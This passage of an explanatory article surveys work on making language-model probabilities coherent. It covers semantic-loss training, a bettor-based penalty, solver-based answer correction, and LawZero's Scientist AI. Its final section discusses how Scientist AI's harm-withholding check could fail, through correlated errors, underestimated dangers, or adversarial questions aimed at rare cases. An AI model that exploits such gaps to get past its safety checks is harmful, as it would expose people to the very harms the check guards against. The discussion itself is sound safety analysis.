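| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication rule, with facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both rules, with facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training a model to follow one logical rule can make it worse at following another. The model trained on implications almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Training on the implication and negation rules together avoided this, and also made the model better at following the reverse rule, which follows from the other two.

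Some of the improvement carried over to new material. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on properties of six general classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 subclasses. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but the score for the reverse rule fell from 0.84 to 0.59. They report that training did not harm fluency, although perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 in the Llama 2 model trained on both rules.

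Each rule mentions only a few statements, so compiling it and computing the penalty takes 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a million rules would take about 42 minutes, not counting the time to query the model. The training program can do this because it handles the rules one at a time. Combining them into one formula would make the count #P-hard in general. But separate penalties enforce less, because a thousand rules that each hold with probability 0.99 may never all hold in the same world. Someone also has to write the rules, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on wrong ones can damage both consistency and fluency.

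### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that some incoherence comes from next-token prediction, the task developers first train language models on. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who writes that a bridge is safe and half from one who writes that it isn't. The first author writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one.

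A bettor can ask the model informally and buy a ticket on "the bridge is safe" at 0.3, then ask formally and sell the same ticket at 0.7, gaining 0.4 whether or not the bridge is safe. Training on more text from the same authors wouldn't remove the gap, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the correct predictions of what the text will say. The model is coherent within each context, since its probabilities for "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge isn't safe" add to 1.

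Dragonevskiy accepts that, in the training text, style is evidence about the author and the probability can reasonably depend on it. But someone who asks a chatbot about the bridge can choose any wording, and that choice has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe. The model can't learn this from prediction alone, because training never compares its answers to two wordings of the same question.

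The reply is convincing for wordings that really are equivalent, but Dragonevskiy's conclusion that only an added penalty can solve the problem is too strong. If the developer rewrote every text in both styles, style would carry no information about the author, and the best prediction would be 0.5 in either context. The theorem also covers only pure prediction, while developers train chatbots further on other tasks.

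### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured incoherence in four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, three of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Dragonevskiy planned to stop if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 per unit staked in every model, and it was 0.024 or less in all four. Dragonevskiy then looked for larger conflicts in the same data. Asking the same question in Russian and in English, in two different answer formats, allowed an average profit of 0.15 for the 1.5-billion model, 0.02 for the 3-billion model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model's conflicts were mostly about mountain heights and river lengths, and almost none were about capital cities.

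The training experiments added a penalty equal to the profit of the best bettor who may combine two answers. For a sentence and its negation with probabilities p and q, this profit is |p + q − 1|/2. Unlike semantic loss, it is zero when both are 0.5. The table gives averages over several runs of the 1.5-billion model:

| Training | Profit on negations | Profit across formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
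|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.14 | Not given | Not given |
| Facts, bettor and calibration | 0.0015 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Training with the bettor reduced its profit on negations about a hundredfold, but two of the four runs with no calibration term collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, both of which keep the bettor's profit low. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

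The calibration term is a squared-error penalty on sentences the developer knows to be true or false. With it, eight of ten runs stayed stable, and accuracy was about the same as with training on facts alone. Used alone, the term also reduced conflicts between a sentence and its negation, because it trains one towards 1 and the other towards 0. Only the bettor reduced conflicts between formats.

This method requires information about which sentences are related. In another experiment, a small network had to learn to tell genuine bets from decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiment. All the sentences came from templates, though, and Dragonevskiy hasn't tested the method on ordinary text.

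Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs dropped to chance on facts. Four further runs with different settings were all stable, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's low median profit was misleading, because a model that answers with near certainty can easily be coherent on simple questions whether or not it knows the answers. For every kind of question, at least 90% of this model's probabilities were above about 0.95 or below 0.05. SmolLM3, the only model from another family in the first test, was much less certain about invented things than about real ones, so this overconfidence may be specific to Qwen.

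One researcher ran these experiments on models far smaller than today's leading ones. A second model family, Phi-3.5, gave similar results. For a phrase that hadn't appeared in training, the profit on negations was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for training on facts alone.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

A program can also leave the model unchanged and revise its answers. Early examples are BeliefBank (2021), by Nora Kassner and colleagues, and ConCoRD (2022), by Eric Mitchell and colleagues. BeliefBank also supplied the facts and rules for Calanzone's experiments. ConCoRD collects a model's answers to a batch of questions and uses a second model to judge which answers imply or contradict each other. A maximum satisfiability solver then flips some of the answers to find the best consistent set.

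Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross can fly" 0.4, and the program treats the first as implying the second. The most likely answers individually are "yes" and "no", but that combination breaks the rule. Of the allowed combinations, "yes, yes" has weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, "no, no" has 0.06 and "no, yes" has 0.04. The solver picks the one with the highest weight, so it changes the second answer to "yes".

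Calanzone and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with 770 million parameters. After training with semantic loss, the model's answers obeyed 99% of the tested implications, compared with 91% for ConCoRD and 83% for the original model. The trained model took 2,405 seconds to answer the test questions, while ConCoRD took 3,669, about 50% longer. However, a solver can enforce every rule it receives for a batch of questions, which training can't guarantee. The solver's guarantee covers only that batch, so the same question may get a different answer in the next.

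Dragonevskiy tried a simpler correction, moving pairs of probabilities to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% for sentences paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs of wordings of the same sentence. A theorem guarantees that moving to the nearest coherent point never increases squared error, but it doesn't cover accuracy, which is based only on whether answers are right or wrong.

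Some newer systems tolerate contradictory answers instead of forcing them into a consistent set. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence. Its system looks separately for support and refutation, and abstains when the results conflict or remain uncertain. This improved a combined accuracy score by about 6 percentage points on two sets of factual questions, but left more questions unanswered.

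In other systems, the model only translates a problem into a formal language, and an ordinary program does the reasoning. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) uses a language restricted to a finite list of objects, which avoids the undecidable questions of arithmetic. According to the paper, this should help only when a problem states its constraints explicitly and the program can catch translation errors. On easy questions, the extra step just adds computation.

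### A predictor built around one distribution

The research organisation LawZero has proposed Scientist AI, a design that aims for coherence from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, a neural network that gives probabilities for statements in natural language, mathematics and code. Training should bring these probabilities as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a broad starting distribution on a fixed set of data.

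Measurements and proved theorems enter the data as facts, but most text enters as a record that a particular source made a claim. In the two-author example, the data would record that one author called the bridge safe and the other called it unsafe. Both records are true, and "the bridge is safe" is a separate statement with its own probability. The predictor can then use an author's style as evidence about the source without treating the user's style as evidence about the bridge.

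The predictor can answer in two ways. The fast way is a direct output from the network, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be potentially incoherent. In the slow way, a second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the matter, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system draws truth values from these probabilities. It then averages the predictor's answers over K such draws:

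Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) · Σ Q(y | x, zₖ)

Here x is the context, y is the statement in question, and zₖ is the kth set of explanatory statements with their truth values. With 20 draws of five statements each, the system needs about 120 predictions instead of one. Potash's test compared these two methods in ordinary language models.

The averages can still conflict, because the Explainer proposes statements for each question separately. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution.

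They also accept that the posterior is usually impossible to compute exactly. Like any coherent distribution, it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the data, which the real predictor can't do. Their accuracy argument assumes that, as training continues, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask. Because the length of questions is limited, there are only finitely many, so the impossibility proof for arithmetic doesn't apply. But they give no rate of convergence and leave measuring the uncertainty from limited computation to future work. Until then, they recommend safety margins and refusing to answer when the error may be large.

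### What the safety argument needs

Scientist AI uses its own predictions as a safety check. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the system would still raise the risk of harm too much even with this check.

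Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group randomly initialised predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small.

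The theorem doesn't require the predictor to be exactly coherent, but coherence is part of the argument that R is small. To cause a harm that takes many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly while its other answers remained consistent. Training penalises probabilities that conflict, so a false explanation has to agree with all the predictor's other answers. But a perfectly coherent predictor can still give every harm a low probability, so the training objective must also penalise distance from the posterior. The paper specifies this requirement but doesn't give an algorithm that meets it.

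Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a real network's errors are unlikely to be independent. The same weights produce all its answers, so a single misunderstanding about manipulation could cause thousands of similar mistakes.

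The argument that C is small depends on never selecting predictors for the effects of their answers on the world. Avoiding such selection removes a direct incentive to cause harm, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

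The argument also assumes that the system would be safe if it used the exact posterior, but the exact posterior might underestimate a danger that barely appears in the data. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Similarly, the accuracy guarantee allows errors on questions that rarely come up, and an adversary could deliberately ask those.
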